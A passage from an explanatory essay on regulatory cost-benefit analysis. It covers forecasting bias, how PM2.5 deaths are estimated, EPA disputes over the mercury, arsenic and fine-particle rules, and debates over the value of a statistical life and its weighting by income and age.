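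Cooper offers an argument without data, but *Biased Policy Professionals* (Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, 2019) reports experiments with staff of the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development. The staff interpreted figures less accurately when the figures concerned a politically charged policy and conflicted with their own views, much as Kahan's participants had. They also changed their choices when the researchers described the same outcomes as losses instead of gains. Discussing a problem with colleagues seemed to reduce some of these errors.

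This fits Cooper's preferred remedy of having somebody inside the agency argue against each proposal. He points to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition and consumer law. Its economists make a recommendation separately from the lawyers on a case, though he warns that this arrangement works less well if the economists report to those lawyers. OIRA's review of other agencies' rules applies the same idea on a larger scale.

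The largest body of evidence on analysts' errors comes from public construction. Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, compared forecasts with results for 2,062 public investment projects, including dams, roads and railways. On average, the projects cost more and brought smaller benefits than forecast. Rail projects cost about 40% more than planners expected and produced about a third less benefit. With errors of that size, a railway expected to cost $1 billion and bring $1.5 billion in benefits would cost $1.4 billion and bring about $1 billion.

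Flyvbjerg and Bester mostly blame optimism, and they call the habit of treating such forecasts as accurate the "cost-benefit fallacy". In earlier work, Flyvbjerg put more of the blame on planners who understate costs to get their projects approved. Other researchers, including Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), object that he measures overruns from early estimates, made before anyone has settled what the project will include.

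Some of the gap would appear even if every forecaster were honest and unbiased. Suppose ten proposed railways would each cost $1.05 billion and bring $1 billion in benefits. Forecasters get the costs right but put the benefits 20% too high for five and 20% too low for the other five, so their forecasts are correct on average. The government builds the five with forecast benefits of $1.2 billion, and each one loses $50 million. Smith and Winkler (2006) call this the optimizer's curse. It affects anyone who picks the option that looks best from a list of uncertain ones, including a minister who picks by instinct.

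Flyvbjerg and Bester want forecasters to start from the results of similar past projects, and to face consequences when they are badly wrong. The British Treasury already tells departments to add an allowance for optimism to their cost estimates. The comparison and the allowance both need a record of similar projects, which exists for railways. In regulation, cost estimates may instead be too high, since the industry that opposes a rule often supplies them.

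### Which errors the procedure removes, moves and adds

Cost-benefit analysis is best at correcting mistakes about how often harms occur and at catching effects that people overlook. An analyst with death records won't conclude that tornadoes kill more people than asthma, and one who has to list costs will at least look for them. Multiplying by the probability also stops a 1% risk from counting nearly as much as a 99% risk. Readers can still refuse to believe the result, as the gun-control experiment suggests, but the agency writing the rule has the correct figure.

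Other errors move from the public's reaction into the figures that analysts use. Sunstein's students, for example, offered an average of $71 to remove a 1-in-1,000,000 risk of cancer and $194 to remove a risk ten times as large. An analyst who derived the value of a statistical life from their answers would divide each payment by the risk it removed:

$71 ÷ 1/1,000,000 = $71 million

$194 ÷ 1/100,000 = $19.4 million

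The students' neglect of probability would nearly quadruple the value of preventing a death from the smaller risk. A calculation that used this value would contain their mistake even if the arithmetic were correct.

Economists know about this problem. *Behavioral Economics and the Conduct of Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Robinson, 2011) recommends relying on preferences that are reasonably well-informed and thoughtful. *Back to Mill?* (Sunstein, 2019) proposes that regulators presume people's choices about their own lives deserve respect, but only if those people have adequate information. Both proposals would exclude the worst answers, but somebody would have to decide which answers count as thoughtful. The obvious candidates are the analysts, whose own views may influence the choice.

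The result of a cost-benefit analysis also looks more certain than it is, a problem that intuition has to a lesser degree. A minister who backs a railway on instinct knows that she is guessing, but if she reads that it will return $1.50 for every dollar spent, she may stop asking how often such forecasts come true. Giving every death the same dollar value can add another error if citizens have a considered reason to treat some deaths differently. An agency can reduce both dangers by reporting a range for each estimate and listing the number of deaths beside their dollar value, so that a reader who rejects the dollar value can still use the count.

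## Counting a diffuse harm, and what gets left out

Analysts calculate the death toll from air pollution rather than adding up death certificates, so readers need to know the method to judge the result. The best-studied case is PM2.5, airborne particles less than 2.5 micrometres across, which are small enough to reach deep into the lungs.

### From the chimney to the death toll

A power plant emits some fine particles directly. It also emits nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide, gases that react in the air to form more particles, sometimes hundreds of miles downwind. To assess a rule, analysts first estimate how many tons of each pollutant it would keep out of the air. They then use a computer model of weather and chemistry to estimate how much particle concentrations would fall in each place, and census figures to count the people who live there.

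To estimate deaths from exposure, analysts rely on studies that follow large groups of people for years. The Harvard Six Cities study, which began in the 1970s, found that people in more polluted cities died sooner. Krewski and colleagues (2009) followed about 500,000 adults the American Cancer Society had recruited. After allowing for smoking and other differences, they found that death rates were about 6% higher for every extra 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air.

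Analysts put that result into a standard formula:

deaths avoided = baseline death rate × (1 − e^(−β × change in concentration)) × population

Here β describes how steeply the death rate rises with pollution. A 6% rise for 10 micrograms gives a β of 0.00583, the natural logarithm of 1.06 divided by 10. Suppose that 10 million people have a yearly death rate of 0.8%, so 80,000 of them die each year, and that a rule cuts the particles they breathe by 1 microgram per cubic metre:

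1 − e^(−0.00583 × 1) = 0.00581

80,000 × 0.00581 = about 465 deaths avoided each year

In practice, analysts repeat the calculation for each age group and each small area of the map, then add up the results.

As with the filter rule, nobody could identify the 465 people whom the cleaner air saved. The drop wouldn't be noticeable in the yearly death toll either, because chance alone can easily move a toll of 80,000 up or down by 500, and a bad flu season can move it further. Someone who rejects the estimate has no better figure to use, and will probably act as if the deaths did not happen.

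Studies of places where the air changed make it less likely that people in polluted cities die sooner for some reason other than pollution. GBH reports that heart and breathing problems fell sharply around a Pennsylvania coke plant after it closed. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, by economists at the research institute Resources for the Future, cites studies in which life expectancy rose as American air got cleaner.

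### How wide an honest range can be

Even researchers who agree that fine particles kill people can disagree about how many. The same 1-microgram cut gives very different results under different assumptions:

| Assumption | Deaths avoided each year |
|---|---|
| American Cancer Society study, low end of its statistical range | about 310 |
| The same study, central estimate | about 465 |
| The same study, high end | about 610 |
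| A 2012 update of the Six Cities study (14% for 10 micrograms) | about 1,040 |
| No harm below the level people already breathe | 0 |

The last row matters most because if particles do no harm below some threshold, and the air is already cleaner than that, the rule saves nobody. According to Resources for the Future, most expert reviews have found no evidence of a threshold. Some recent studies suggest that each microgram does more damage in fairly clean air than in dirty air, but there is less evidence about fairly clean air because few people in the older studies breathed it.

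The problem was worse for arsenic in drinking water, the subject of Sunstein's experiment with law students. In January 2001 the EPA cut the legal limit from 50 parts per billion to 10. It expected the new limit to prevent 37 to 56 cases of bladder and lung cancer a year, 21 to 30 of them fatal. It valued these benefits at $140 million to $198 million a year and put the costs at about $206 million. The agency also thought the limit might prevent diabetes and heart disease, but it had no numbers for them.

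Much of the evidence came from villages in Taiwan where people had drunk from wells with far more arsenic than American tap water contains. Analysts had to estimate the risk at American levels without knowing whether it falls in proportion to the dose or faster. Two economists, Jason Burnett and Robert Hahn, calculated that the rule's costs would exceed its benefits by about $190 million a year. A National Research Council panel then concluded that the EPA had underestimated the cancer risk. George W. Bush's administration, which had suspended the new limit in March 2001, decided in October to keep it.

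Sunstein concluded in *The Arithmetic of Arsenic* (2002) that the science supported only a wide range of benefit estimates, and that officials had to use judgment to choose within it. The calculation was still useful because it showed that the decision was close. The EPA's own figures come to between $7 million and $10 million for each death prevented. A politician who called the arsenic limit obviously necessary or obviously wasteful was claiming to know more than the analysts did.

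### Mercury, soot and indirect benefits

The EPA expected its 2011 rule on mercury from power plants to cost $9.6 billion a year and bring benefits of $37 billion to $90 billion, but reducing mercury accounted for only $4 million to $6 million of those benefits. Almost all the rest came from reducing fine particles, because the equipment that captures mercury and other toxic metals also captures soot and the gases that form it. The EPA expected this cleaner air to prevent 4,200 to 11,000 early deaths a year.

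Economists call such gains indirect benefits, ancillary benefits or co-benefits. Opponents of the mercury rule said the EPA was using a law about toxic metals to regulate soot, which Congress had covered elsewhere in the Clean Air Act. They also said it was absurd to spend $9.6 billion for $6 million of mercury benefits.

In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the EPA had acted unreasonably when it decided that regulating the plants was "appropriate and necessary" without considering cost. Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that it was not rational to spend billions for "a few dollars in health or environmental benefits". But the Court did not decide whether the EPA could count the benefits of reducing soot, as The National Law Review's *The EPA's MATS Repeal May Signal a Broader Shift on Ancillary Benefits* (2026) explains. The EPA has since changed its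 position with each administration. It gave these benefits little weight in 2020, relied partly on them in 2023 and 2024, and rejected them again in 2026.

The economic case for counting a rule's side benefits is strong. Preventing a heart attack through cleaner air is equally valuable whether the rule targets soot or mercury. Resources for the Future gives the example of the 55-mile-per-hour national speed limit, which Congress passed in 1974 to save fuel and which also reduced road deaths. Analysts already count harmful side effects, such as the extra carbon dioxide from running pollution controls, so leaving out the helpful ones would bias the result.

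The opponents' one good economic argument is that there may be a cheaper way to get the same benefit. Suppose a mercury rule costs $10 billion and brings $50 billion in benefits from less soot, but a rule aimed at soot would bring the same $50 billion for $3 billion. The mercury rule then looks worthwhile only if it isn't compared with the soot rule, because the extra $7 billion pays only for the reduction in mercury. The remedy is to include the soot rule among the alternatives. Leaving soot deaths out of the analysis would hide the main benefit of both rules.

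The mercury figure was incomplete. The EPA had priced only one effect, the slightly lower intelligence of children whose mothers ate freshwater fish their families had caught. It put no price on possible heart disease or on mercury in ocean fish. Giang and Selin (2016) included both and estimated that the benefits of cutting mercury were worth billions of dollars.

### When an effect has no number

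In 2011 the EPA told readers that it had left out some of mercury's effects, but many people still treated $6 million as the whole benefit of reducing mercury. Effects described only in words, such as heart disease, are easy to overlook because readers can't include them when they subtract costs from benefits.

The EPA tightened its mercury rule in 2024 and repealed most of the changes in February 2026. According to the EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Final Repeal of Amendments* (2026), the repeal will save power companies about $78 million a year and lead to as much as 1,500 more pounds of mercury a year, along with up to 7 tons of other toxic metals. The agency wrote that it could not price the harm from the metals, then stated that the net benefits "are the cost savings", which counts the harm as zero in the total.

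Including the missing benefits might not have changed the decision. Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards* reports that in 2024 the EPA expected the tighter limits to cost $860 million and bring $300 million in health benefits and $130 million in climate benefits. Since the expected costs exceeded these benefits, the agency could have counted the health benefits and still argued for repeal. Readers would then have seen the health benefits lost through repeal, and could have asked whether less mercury was worth the remaining $430 million.

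That question is an example of break-even analysis, which calculates how large or how likely an unquantified benefit must be for a policy to be worth its cost. Suppose a rule costs $50 million a year and brings $30 million in benefits that analysts can price. It also protects 40,000 children from a slight loss of learning ability, which they cannot price:

($50 million − $30 million) ÷ 40,000 = $500 a child each year

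Officials who think the protection is worth more than $500 a year for each child should adopt the rule. The same method works when the probability is unknown. If the unpriced benefit is a lower chance of a $4 billion accident, the rule must cut that chance by at least $20 million ÷ $4 billion, or 1 in 200 a year, to break even.

Sunstein defended this approach in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014), and the legal scholar Daniel Farber replied that the case for it was "uneasy". One difficulty is that a break-even value helps only if somebody roughly knows the true value. Dividing the $78 million that the 2026 repeal saves by 1,500 pounds of mercury gives a break-even value of about $50,000 a pound, leaving aside soot and the other metals. Few people could say whether a pound of mercury in the air does more or less than $50,000 of damage. If they guess, the decision still depends on intuitive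 judgment at the last step.

Break-even analysis also becomes awkward when several effects lack numbers, since many combinations of values would break even. And an agency cannot use it to find the best version of a rule, because three versions might each seem likely to pass the test even though one would do much more good than the others.

An agency that wants a rule can declare the break-even value obviously low enough without any new evidence. But it has to state the value, which critics can then challenge. This is better than an analysis that describes an effect in words and leaves it out of the total.

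### The EPA stops estimating the benefits of cleaner air

These disputes concerned effects that are hard to measure, whereas the effects of fine particles had been measured with great success. Between 2006 and 2016, EPA rules accounted for 71% of the monetized benefits of major federal rules, and air-quality rules accounted for 95% of that share, according to the Cato Institute. In January 2026 the EPA announced that it would no longer put a dollar value on the benefits of reducing fine particles or ozone, the main ingredient of smog.

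The announcement came with the limits on nitrogen oxides from gas turbines that Fraas and his colleagues protested. When the EPA proposed stricter limits in 2024, it estimated long-term health benefits of up to $670 million, according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*. The final analysis only described the diseases the pollution causes.

The EPA (2026) justified the change by saying that its past practice had given the public "a false sense of precision". It made several more specific complaints:

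- Analysts had published single estimates when they should have given only ranges, or only the tons of pollution avoided.
- They had often multiplied tons by a national average benefit for each ton, although a ton emitted near a city harms more people than a ton emitted in a desert.
- As the air gets cleaner, more of the estimated benefits come from places that already meet the national air-quality standards, where the effects on health are less certain.
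- Most of the benefits of many air rules had come from particles and ozone, even when the rules were about something else.

The agency promised to have independent experts review any new methods and to resume pricing the benefits once it had enough confidence in its models, but it gave no date for resuming.

Resources for the Future answers that the EPA had been reporting uncertainty for decades. The agency's software, BenMAP, produces a range as well as a central estimate for the deaths and their dollar value. EPA analysts had shown how much of the benefit came from air that already met the standard, and published separate results from two major studies because they didn't know which was closer to the truth. The national standard is also a policy choice, and when the EPA tightened it in 2024, the agency said the evidence pointed to harm below it.

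The EPA has a better complaint about how earlier officials advertised their results. When the agency tightened the standard for fine particles from 12 micrograms per cubic metre to 9, it promised in a press release "up to" 4,500 fewer early deaths and as much as $77 in benefits for each dollar spent. Those figures came from the top of the range. Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* reports the full range of $22 billion to $46 billion in net benefits, against $590 million in costs. The low end is about $37 for each dollar. An honest press release would have given both ends, and the standard would have easily passed a cost-benefit test at either.

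The objection to using a national average for each ton is also reasonable, and Resources for the Future hardly addresses it. But the EPA could answer it by modelling where the pollution goes. It did this for the mercury repeal when it mapped the expected changes in fine particles across the country, but it didn't calculate the resulting deaths. The EPA already had the concentrations, so the formula needed only death rates, population figures and a value for β. The maps used a scale of thousandths of a microgram, so the number of deaths may well have been small.

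The complaint about indirect benefits also doesn't fit the turbine rule well. As the EPA explains in its analysis, nitrogen oxides do much of their damage by helping to form ozone and fine particles, so the particles are a main reason for regulating the gas.

The agency treated costs differently. It said it did not know how many companies would build a new kind of large, efficient turbine that the rule allows to pollute more, so it assumed two to four every five years. It also assumed how often the turbines would run over 30 years and what gas would cost. Using these assumptions, it calculated that the whole rule would save industry between $33.8 million and $87.0 million by 2032, at the lower of its two discount rates. It discussed the uncertainty of its cost estimates in one short paragraph. If the benefits should be left out because they rest on doubtful assumptions, so should these savings.

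In a statement Newsday printed, an EPA spokeswoman said that not monetizing the health effects was not the same as "not considering or not valuing" them. An agency can count deaths without pricing them, but the EPA stopped reporting both the deaths and the dollar values. It reported only tons of pollution, and few readers know whether a thousand tons of nitrogen oxides is a lot.

Susan Dudley, who ran OIRA under George W. Bush, takes a middle position in The Regulatory Review's *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles*. She thinks the EPA exaggerated the benefits by relying on cautious assumptions at several steps, treating all fine particles as equally toxic, and valuing an 80-year-old's remaining life as highly as a child's. She wants the agency to publish its most likely estimate with a reasonable range around it, but says that leaving the benefits out cannot be the solution.

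Dudley's weakest argument is that it "strains credulity" that one pollutant could account for half the benefits of all federal regulation. Fine particles reach almost everyone in the country, so a large total is possible. A surprising total is a good reason to check the estimate, but it is not evidence that the estimate is wrong.

### Later rules and court rulings

The change may have less effect on decisions than its critics fear. Jeff Holmstead, who ran the EPA's air office under George W. Bush, told Axios that the agency had lately used its benefit figures mostly to win public support for rules, and seldom to choose between them. Bryan Hubbell, who worked at the EPA for 27 years before joining Resources for the Future, replied that a range of benefits did help officials set the wider direction of policy. Even if Holmstead is right, winning public support matters when a harm is diffuse,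 because without the figures people may not know that it causes deaths.

The turbine rule remains in force. The Environmental Defense Fund and other groups asked the EPA to reconsider it, and in December 2026 the agency refused on all but three limited points, according to Headwaters Wire's *EPA denies one petition, partially denies another on turbine emission standards* (2026).

In June 2026 a federal appeals court refused to let the EPA abandon the 2024 standard for fine particles. The Associated Press's *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot* (2026) reports that the agency had attacked its own earlier decision for ignoring costs, and that the three judges unanimously found its arguments "lack merit". States and business groups have asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. Shapiro and Burrus, two Manhattan Institute lawyers, support them in their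 *Amicus Brief*, arguing that the EPA reviewed too little of the science and that wildfire smoke puts the limit out of reach in many places. The appeals court's ruling protects the standard but does not require the EPA to estimate the benefits of other rules.

The challenges to the mercury repeal could settle more. Environmental groups and several states sued in March 2026, and by late June the court had received no significant arguments on the merits. No statute clearly requires a full cost-benefit analysis here, but courts can strike down a decision if an agency "entirely" ignored an important part of the problem. The National Law Review suggests judges may ask why the EPA didn't use the tools it had for estimating the health effects.

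Meanwhile, the EPA made a much larger decision in September 2026, when it repealed limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. It had once expected the limits to prevent 1,200 deaths in 2035 alone by also reducing other pollutants. Schwartz, in *Trump EPA repeals coal, gas power plant pollution limits*, reports that the agency claimed the repeal would save $310 billion. Human Rights Watch's *US Revokes Limits on Power Plants' Climate Pollution* (2026) puts the savings far lower, at $370 million, and notes that the agency did not publish an estimate of the harm to public health.

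Outside researchers have tried to supply the missing estimates. In Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, Neal Fann, Daniel Mork and Hubbell estimate that the health benefits lost through the power-plant repeal are worth more than twice the savings the EPA claimed. They expect 95,000 early deaths between 2032 and 2050 from that repeal, the repeal of carbon limits for cars and a planned weakening of other vehicle standards combined. Their figures depend on contested assumptions about future electricity demand and the effects of particles, and the EPA could have responded with its own estimate.

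## Putting a price on lives and nature

When the EPA stopped pricing the health benefits of cleaner air, critics accused it of valuing a human life at zero. Its press secretary, Brigit Hirsch, defended the decision by saying that "dollars and cents don't define their worth", Lubin reports in *Trump team accused of lowering the value of a human life*. Both sides spoke as if the EPA's old figure, about $11.7 million, were an estimate of what a person is worth, which is much broader than what economists mean by it.

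### Where $10 million comes from

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is what people would pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. Suppose someone would pay at most $1,000 to lower her risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000:

$1,000 ÷ 1/10,000 = $10 million

If 10,000 people like her each pay $1,000, they spend $10 million together and can expect one fewer death among them. None of them has named a price for her own life, because the VSL is a rate. Viscusi (2017), in *Best Estimate Selection Bias in the Value of a Statistical Life*, describes it as the trade-off between money and the risk of death. A person who pays $1,000 for a slightly safer year hasn't offered to pay $10 million, just as a driver who does 60 miles an hour for one minute hasn't travelled 60 miles.

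When analysts began applying cost-benefit analysis to transport in the 1960s, they usually priced a death by the economic output lost. The European Commission's *Monetary valuation of road safety* points out that this older method gave no value to saving children or retired people.

Most American estimates now come from wages. Dangerous jobs tend to pay more than safe ones that need similar skills, and Resources for the Future's *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life* explains that the extra pay reveals how workers trade money against risk. Economists collect data on many workers and fit an equation such as:

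yearly pay = a + b × yearly risk of death + effects of education, experience and so on

If workers who face an extra 1-in-10,000 risk earn $1,000 more than otherwise similar workers, then b, the VSL, is $10 million. The method assumes that workers know their risks and could take a safer job. The Center for Progressive Reform notes that union members get much more extra pay for danger than other workers, so the wage difference may partly measure bargaining power.

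The alternative is to ask people what they would pay to reduce a risk, for instance for a safer car. Surveys can include pensioners and cover cancer as well as workplace accidents, but respondents don't actually have to pay. The United States has historically relied on wage data and Europe on surveys, according to *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment*, a review by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

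US agencies currently use these values:

| Agency | Central VSL | Prices of |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental Protection Agency | $10.7 million | 2022 |
| Department of Transportation | $14.2 million | 2025 |
| Department of Health and Human Services | $14.1 million | 2025 |

The transport figure comes from DOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for prices and incomes. For health rules, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley 2026) gives a range of $6.6 million to $21.5 million around the central value. A rule that costs $12 million for each death prevented would pass a cost-benefit test at the central value but fail at the bottom of the range.

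EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2024) lists the 26 estimates behind the agency's value per statistical life, which range from $1.3 million to $30.2 million. They date from 1974 to 1991, and the agency concedes that they may reflect "obsolete preferences for risk and income". In *Revisiting EPA's Value per Statistical Life*, Cropper, Joiner and Krupnick (2024) conclude that newer research is good enough to replace them. Choosing among newer studies can also introduce bias. Viscusi found that researchers tend to publish estimates that look plausible, and that this bias is worse in collections of supposedly "best" estimates.

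European governments use lower figures. *An analysis of official road crash cost estimates in European countries* found values for preventing a road death that ranged from €0.7 million to €3.0 million across 31 countries, in 2015 prices. But *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis*, in which the OECD pooled studies published since 2009, gives almost the same value for the European Union ($8.4 million) as for the United States ($8.5 million). Much of the gap between official figures may therefore come from the age and type of the studies that governments chose. New Zealand's transport agency raised its value from NZ$5 million to NZ$12.5 million in a single year after reviewing foreign research, presumably without a matching change in how much New Zealanders valued their lives.

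None of these figures is the sum a person would accept to die, the compensation a widow deserves or a limit on what to spend rescuing a trapped miner. Officials know that the name misleads people. EPA (2016) called the term "often-misunderstood" and planned to replace it, and Britain's government uses "value of a prevented fatality" instead.

### Things people refuse to sell

Some critics object to putting any price on lives and nature, whatever the price is called. The political scientist Steven Kelman, in *Cost-Benefit Analysis: An Ethical Critique* (1981), argued that people show how much they value some things by refusing to sell them. A friend who tells you the price at which he would betray you has damaged the friendship, even if the price is enormous. Kelman also thought some acts were right even when their costs exceeded their benefits, such as speaking out against a tyrant with no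 hope of changing anything.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson made a related argument in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), that people value different goods in different ways. Someone may use a car, respect a colleague and feel awe at a forest. In her view, money measures how much people want a thing for their own use, so it fits the car much better than the colleague or the forest. She also doubts that wages show what workers think their lives are worth, since a miner may take a dangerous job because he feels obliged to support his children.

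Heinzerling and Ackerman add that the word "statistical" hides the fact that particular people will be dead after the factory runs its furnaces, even though ten million people each face only a small risk beforehand. No court would let the owner kill a named neighbour because he could show that the savings exceeded $10 million.

Economists usually reply that governments trade lives against money anyway when they set budgets. Robert Solow, answering Kelman, wrote that cost-benefit analysis is needed only when a society has to give up some of one good thing to get more of another.

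Solow's reply shows that governments can't avoid trade-offs, but it doesn't show that they need a single rate of exchange for all of them. Parents who rent a cheaper flat on a busier road trade some of their child's safety for money. They could still reasonably reject a price list for that safety, because what they would give up depends on why the danger exists and who would profit from it.

American law also sometimes avoids putting a price on lives. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) describes how Congress told the EPA to set many air standards without weighing industry's costs against the dollar value of health, and observes that the Clean Air Act produced very large health benefits under this approach. The approach is harder to apply to pollutants like fine particles, for which researchers have found no safe level, because an order to protect health gives no reason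 to stop at 9 micrograms rather than 8 or 3. The EPA must still choose a limit, and it can't fully explain its choice if it may not mention cost.

Kelman's principle would still require officials to give unpriced deaths serious weight in some other way. The legal scholar Richard Revesz warns in KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) that benefits become easier to ignore when an agency prices only the costs, as the EPA now does for fine particles and ozone.

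### Rich people's risks and poor people's risks

Richer people will usually pay more for safety. Kearsley assumes that the VSL rises in proportion to income as the country grows richer. If the same rule held between people, someone with half the average income would have a VSL of $5 million and someone with twice the average would have a VSL of $20 million. An agency that used those figures would give the richest suburbs the cleanest air.

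US agencies avoid this by using one average for everybody. The EPA's science advisers endorsed raising the VSL as incomes grow, but not varying it between rich and poor Americans. Analysts usually vary it between countries, however. OECD estimates range from about $1 million in low- and middle-income countries to as much as $8.5 million in rich ones, though the organisation accepts that a group of countries such as the European Union may prefer a single value. In 1995 delegates from developing countries protested when a chapter for the UN's climate panel drew on studies that valued a death in a rich country at about 15 times a death in a poor one.

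Whether using an average VSL helps poor people depends on who pays. The filters in the earlier example cost $50 a year for each person downwind and, at a VSL of $10 million, give each of them a benefit valued at $100. Suppose a poor resident would pay only $40 for the extra safety. If the factory's owners pay, she gets safety she values at $40 for free. If the factory passes the cost on to her through higher prices, the government has made her spend $50 on something she values at $40, and she might have preferred to spend the money on food. Sunstein has used this argument to defend lower VSLs for poor people when they pay for their own protection.

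Another answer is to adjust the whole calculation for income, costs included. In November 2023 the Biden administration revised Circular A-4, the White House guidance that tells agencies how to analyse rules, and allowed them to apply distributional weights. The reason is that an extra $100 matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. The guidance suggested this formula:

weight = (median income ÷ person's income)^1.4

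A dollar counts as about $2.64 for someone on half the median income and about $0.38 for someone on twice the median. These weights can overturn a result. Take the version of the filter rule with $450 million in benefits and $500 million in costs, and suppose the residents earn half the median and the owners twice the median:

$450 million × 2.64 = about $1,190 million

$500 million × 0.38 = about $190 million

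The weights turn a net loss of $50 million into a net gain of about $1 billion. Opponents of weights say that taxes and benefits can help poor people more cheaply than regulation can, and that an agency could justify almost any rule by adjusting the exponent. Supporters answer that Congress rarely compensates the people a rule harms, and that counting every dollar equally is also a choice of weights, with the exponent set at zero. They are right about that last point, but such a large change in the result is a good reason to publish the unweighted total as well. In January 2025 Trump ordered the 2023 guidance withdrawn, and agencies went back to the 2003 version, which has no such weights.

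Using a single value of a statistical life (VSL) for everyone already acts as a partial weight. For example, a VSL of $10 million doubles the value of safety to someone whose own VSL is $5 million, but leaves her costs unadjusted.

### The "senior death discount"

Many of the people who die from fine-particle pollution are old. In an alternative set of estimates for Clear Skies, George W. Bush's plan to cut pollution from power plants, the EPA valued preventing an older person's death at 37% less than preventing a younger adult's. It took this discount from a British survey of the 1980s. Opponents called it the "senior death discount", pensioners' groups protested, and in May 2003 the head of the EPA, Christine Todd Whitman, promised to stop using it.

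The argument for some adjustment to the value of a statistical life (VSL) is that safety policies postpone death by very different lengths of time. Kearsley divides a VSL of $14.1 million by 23.1, the number of years a 40-year-old can expect to live when later years count for less than earlier ones, and gets $611,000 per year of life. At that rate, giving a dying patient six more months is worth about $300,000. Under a single VSL, those six months would be worth $14.1 million, the same as saving someone in middle age.

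Sunstein favours counting the years of life saved, and thinks this treats everyone fairly because, over a lifetime, each person gets more protection when young and less when old. But people who are already old when the policy begins get only the lesser protection, and they were the ones who objected.

If the VSL is supposed to reflect what people would pay, the data don't support a simple discount for older people either. The EPA's review found wage studies in which the VSL peaks in middle age, others in which it keeps rising, and surveys in which people over 70 were willing to pay slightly less than younger people or no less. An 80-year-old has fewer years to protect, but may also have savings and little else to spend them on. *A Tale of the Tails* criticises both discounts for the old and premiums for the young as arbitrary, and recommends using the value of a life-year only for small changes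 in life expectancy.

In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission told its analysts to test their results with a value of a statistical life (VSL) of about $26 million for children, twice the adult figure. It withdrew the guidance in a Federal Register notice (2026), objecting that the evidence came from only four surveys, some of them of parents in Milan and Orlando. The VSL would also have halved when a child turned 18. And the commission, which regulates cribs and toys, feared it would appear to have inflated the benefits of its own rules.

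Most agencies have gone back to one value for all ages, which is itself a judgment that a death at 85 and a death at 5 are equally bad. They can partly offset this judgment by publishing the ages of the people a rule would save, as the EPA advises its analysts to do.

### A price for small risks

The OECD defines the value of a statistical life (VSL) as a marginal rate, so it holds only for risks close to those that people faced or read about. At the same rate, someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death would have to pay $5 million to avoid a 1-in-2 risk, which is more than most people have.

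A simple model shows where the rate stops holding. Suppose a person has $1 million, her well-being rises with the logarithm of her wealth, and she thinks death is as bad as having only $45 in total. Her VSL is then $10 million for tiny risks. The most she would pay to remove a risk p is $1 million × (1 − e^(−10p)), and the least she would accept to take it on is $1 million × (e^(10p/(1−p)) − 1).

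| Risk of death | VSL × risk | Most she would pay to avoid it | Least she would accept to face it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,001 |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $95,000 | $106,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $1 million | $632,000 | $2.0 million |
| 1 in 2 | $5 million | $993,000 | $22 billion |

The three amounts are about the same for tiny risks but unrelated for a 1-in-2 risk. As the risk approaches certainty, the amount she would accept grows without limit.

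Defenders of the VSL can fairly say that most regulation falls in the top row. The filter rule, for example, changes each person's risk by 1 in 100,000. The problem arises when an analyst multiplies $10 million by the population to price a disaster that could kill most of it, because no wage study or survey has measured a trade-off of that size.

The large gap in the last column also matters when someone imposes the risk. Asking residents what they would pay to keep a factory's smoke away assumes that the factory has the right to emit it. If the residents have a right to clean air, the question should be how much they would accept to allow the smoke, and the answer may be much higher. Kelman raised this objection to economists, who mostly use willingness to pay because the answers are lower and easier to believe.

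### When the survey repeats the mistake

Neglect of probability can affect the VSL itself, as the answers from Sunstein's law students showed. For small risks, economic theory predicts that someone who would pay $100 to cut a risk by 1 in 100,000 should pay close to $200 to cut it by 2 in 100,000. The top rows of the table follow this pattern.

In *Willingness to Pay for Health Protection* (1999), James Hammitt and John Graham, who later ran OIRA, examined whether people would pay proportionally more for a larger cut in risk. They reviewed some two dozen surveys on health risks and found that many had never tested this. In those that had, people usually offered more for a larger cut, but the increase was far less than proportional. Their own telephone surveys gave similar results.

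Asking people about a smaller risk produces a higher value of a statistical life (VSL), so an analyst who wanted a high figure could get one by asking about a tiny risk.

Better surveys reduce the problem. Phaedra Corso, Hammitt and Graham (2001) showed some respondents a picture of the risk, and the answers of those who saw it as a field of dots were consistent with proportionality. Lisa Robinson and Hammitt (2016), whose review supplies the health department's values, accepted only surveys whose respondents showed some sensitivity to the size of the risk. Wage studies avoid the hypothetical question but have a similar weakness, since a worker who underestimates a danger won't demand extra pay for it. The OECD found that wage studies and surveys give similar averages, which is reassuring but could also mean that their errors are about the same size.

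Nature is harder to price because wages can't be used to measure what an unspoilt coast is worth to someone who will never visit it. After the Exxon Valdez spill in 1989, researchers working for the state of Alaska asked households across the country what they would pay to prevent a similar spill. The median answer was $31, which came to $2.8 billion for the whole country. Exxon, whose experts produced the study of birds in oil ponds, attacked the method. In 1991 the company settled with the state and federal governments for about $1 billion.

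The federal agency responsible for the oceans, NOAA, then asked a panel led by Solow and another Nobel laureate, Kenneth Arrow, whether such surveys could be reliable. In 1993 the panel gave a qualified yes. It recommended interviewing people in person, asking them to vote yes or no on a programme with a stated cost, and reminding them that the money could buy other things. It also said that a survey would be unreliable if the answers varied too little with the size of the damage.

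NOAA's proposed rules turned that last condition into a scope test, which required only a detectable difference between the answers. Arrow, Solow and two other panel members objected that this was too weak, because even a one-dollar difference is detectable with enough respondents. The difference should be large enough to make sense.

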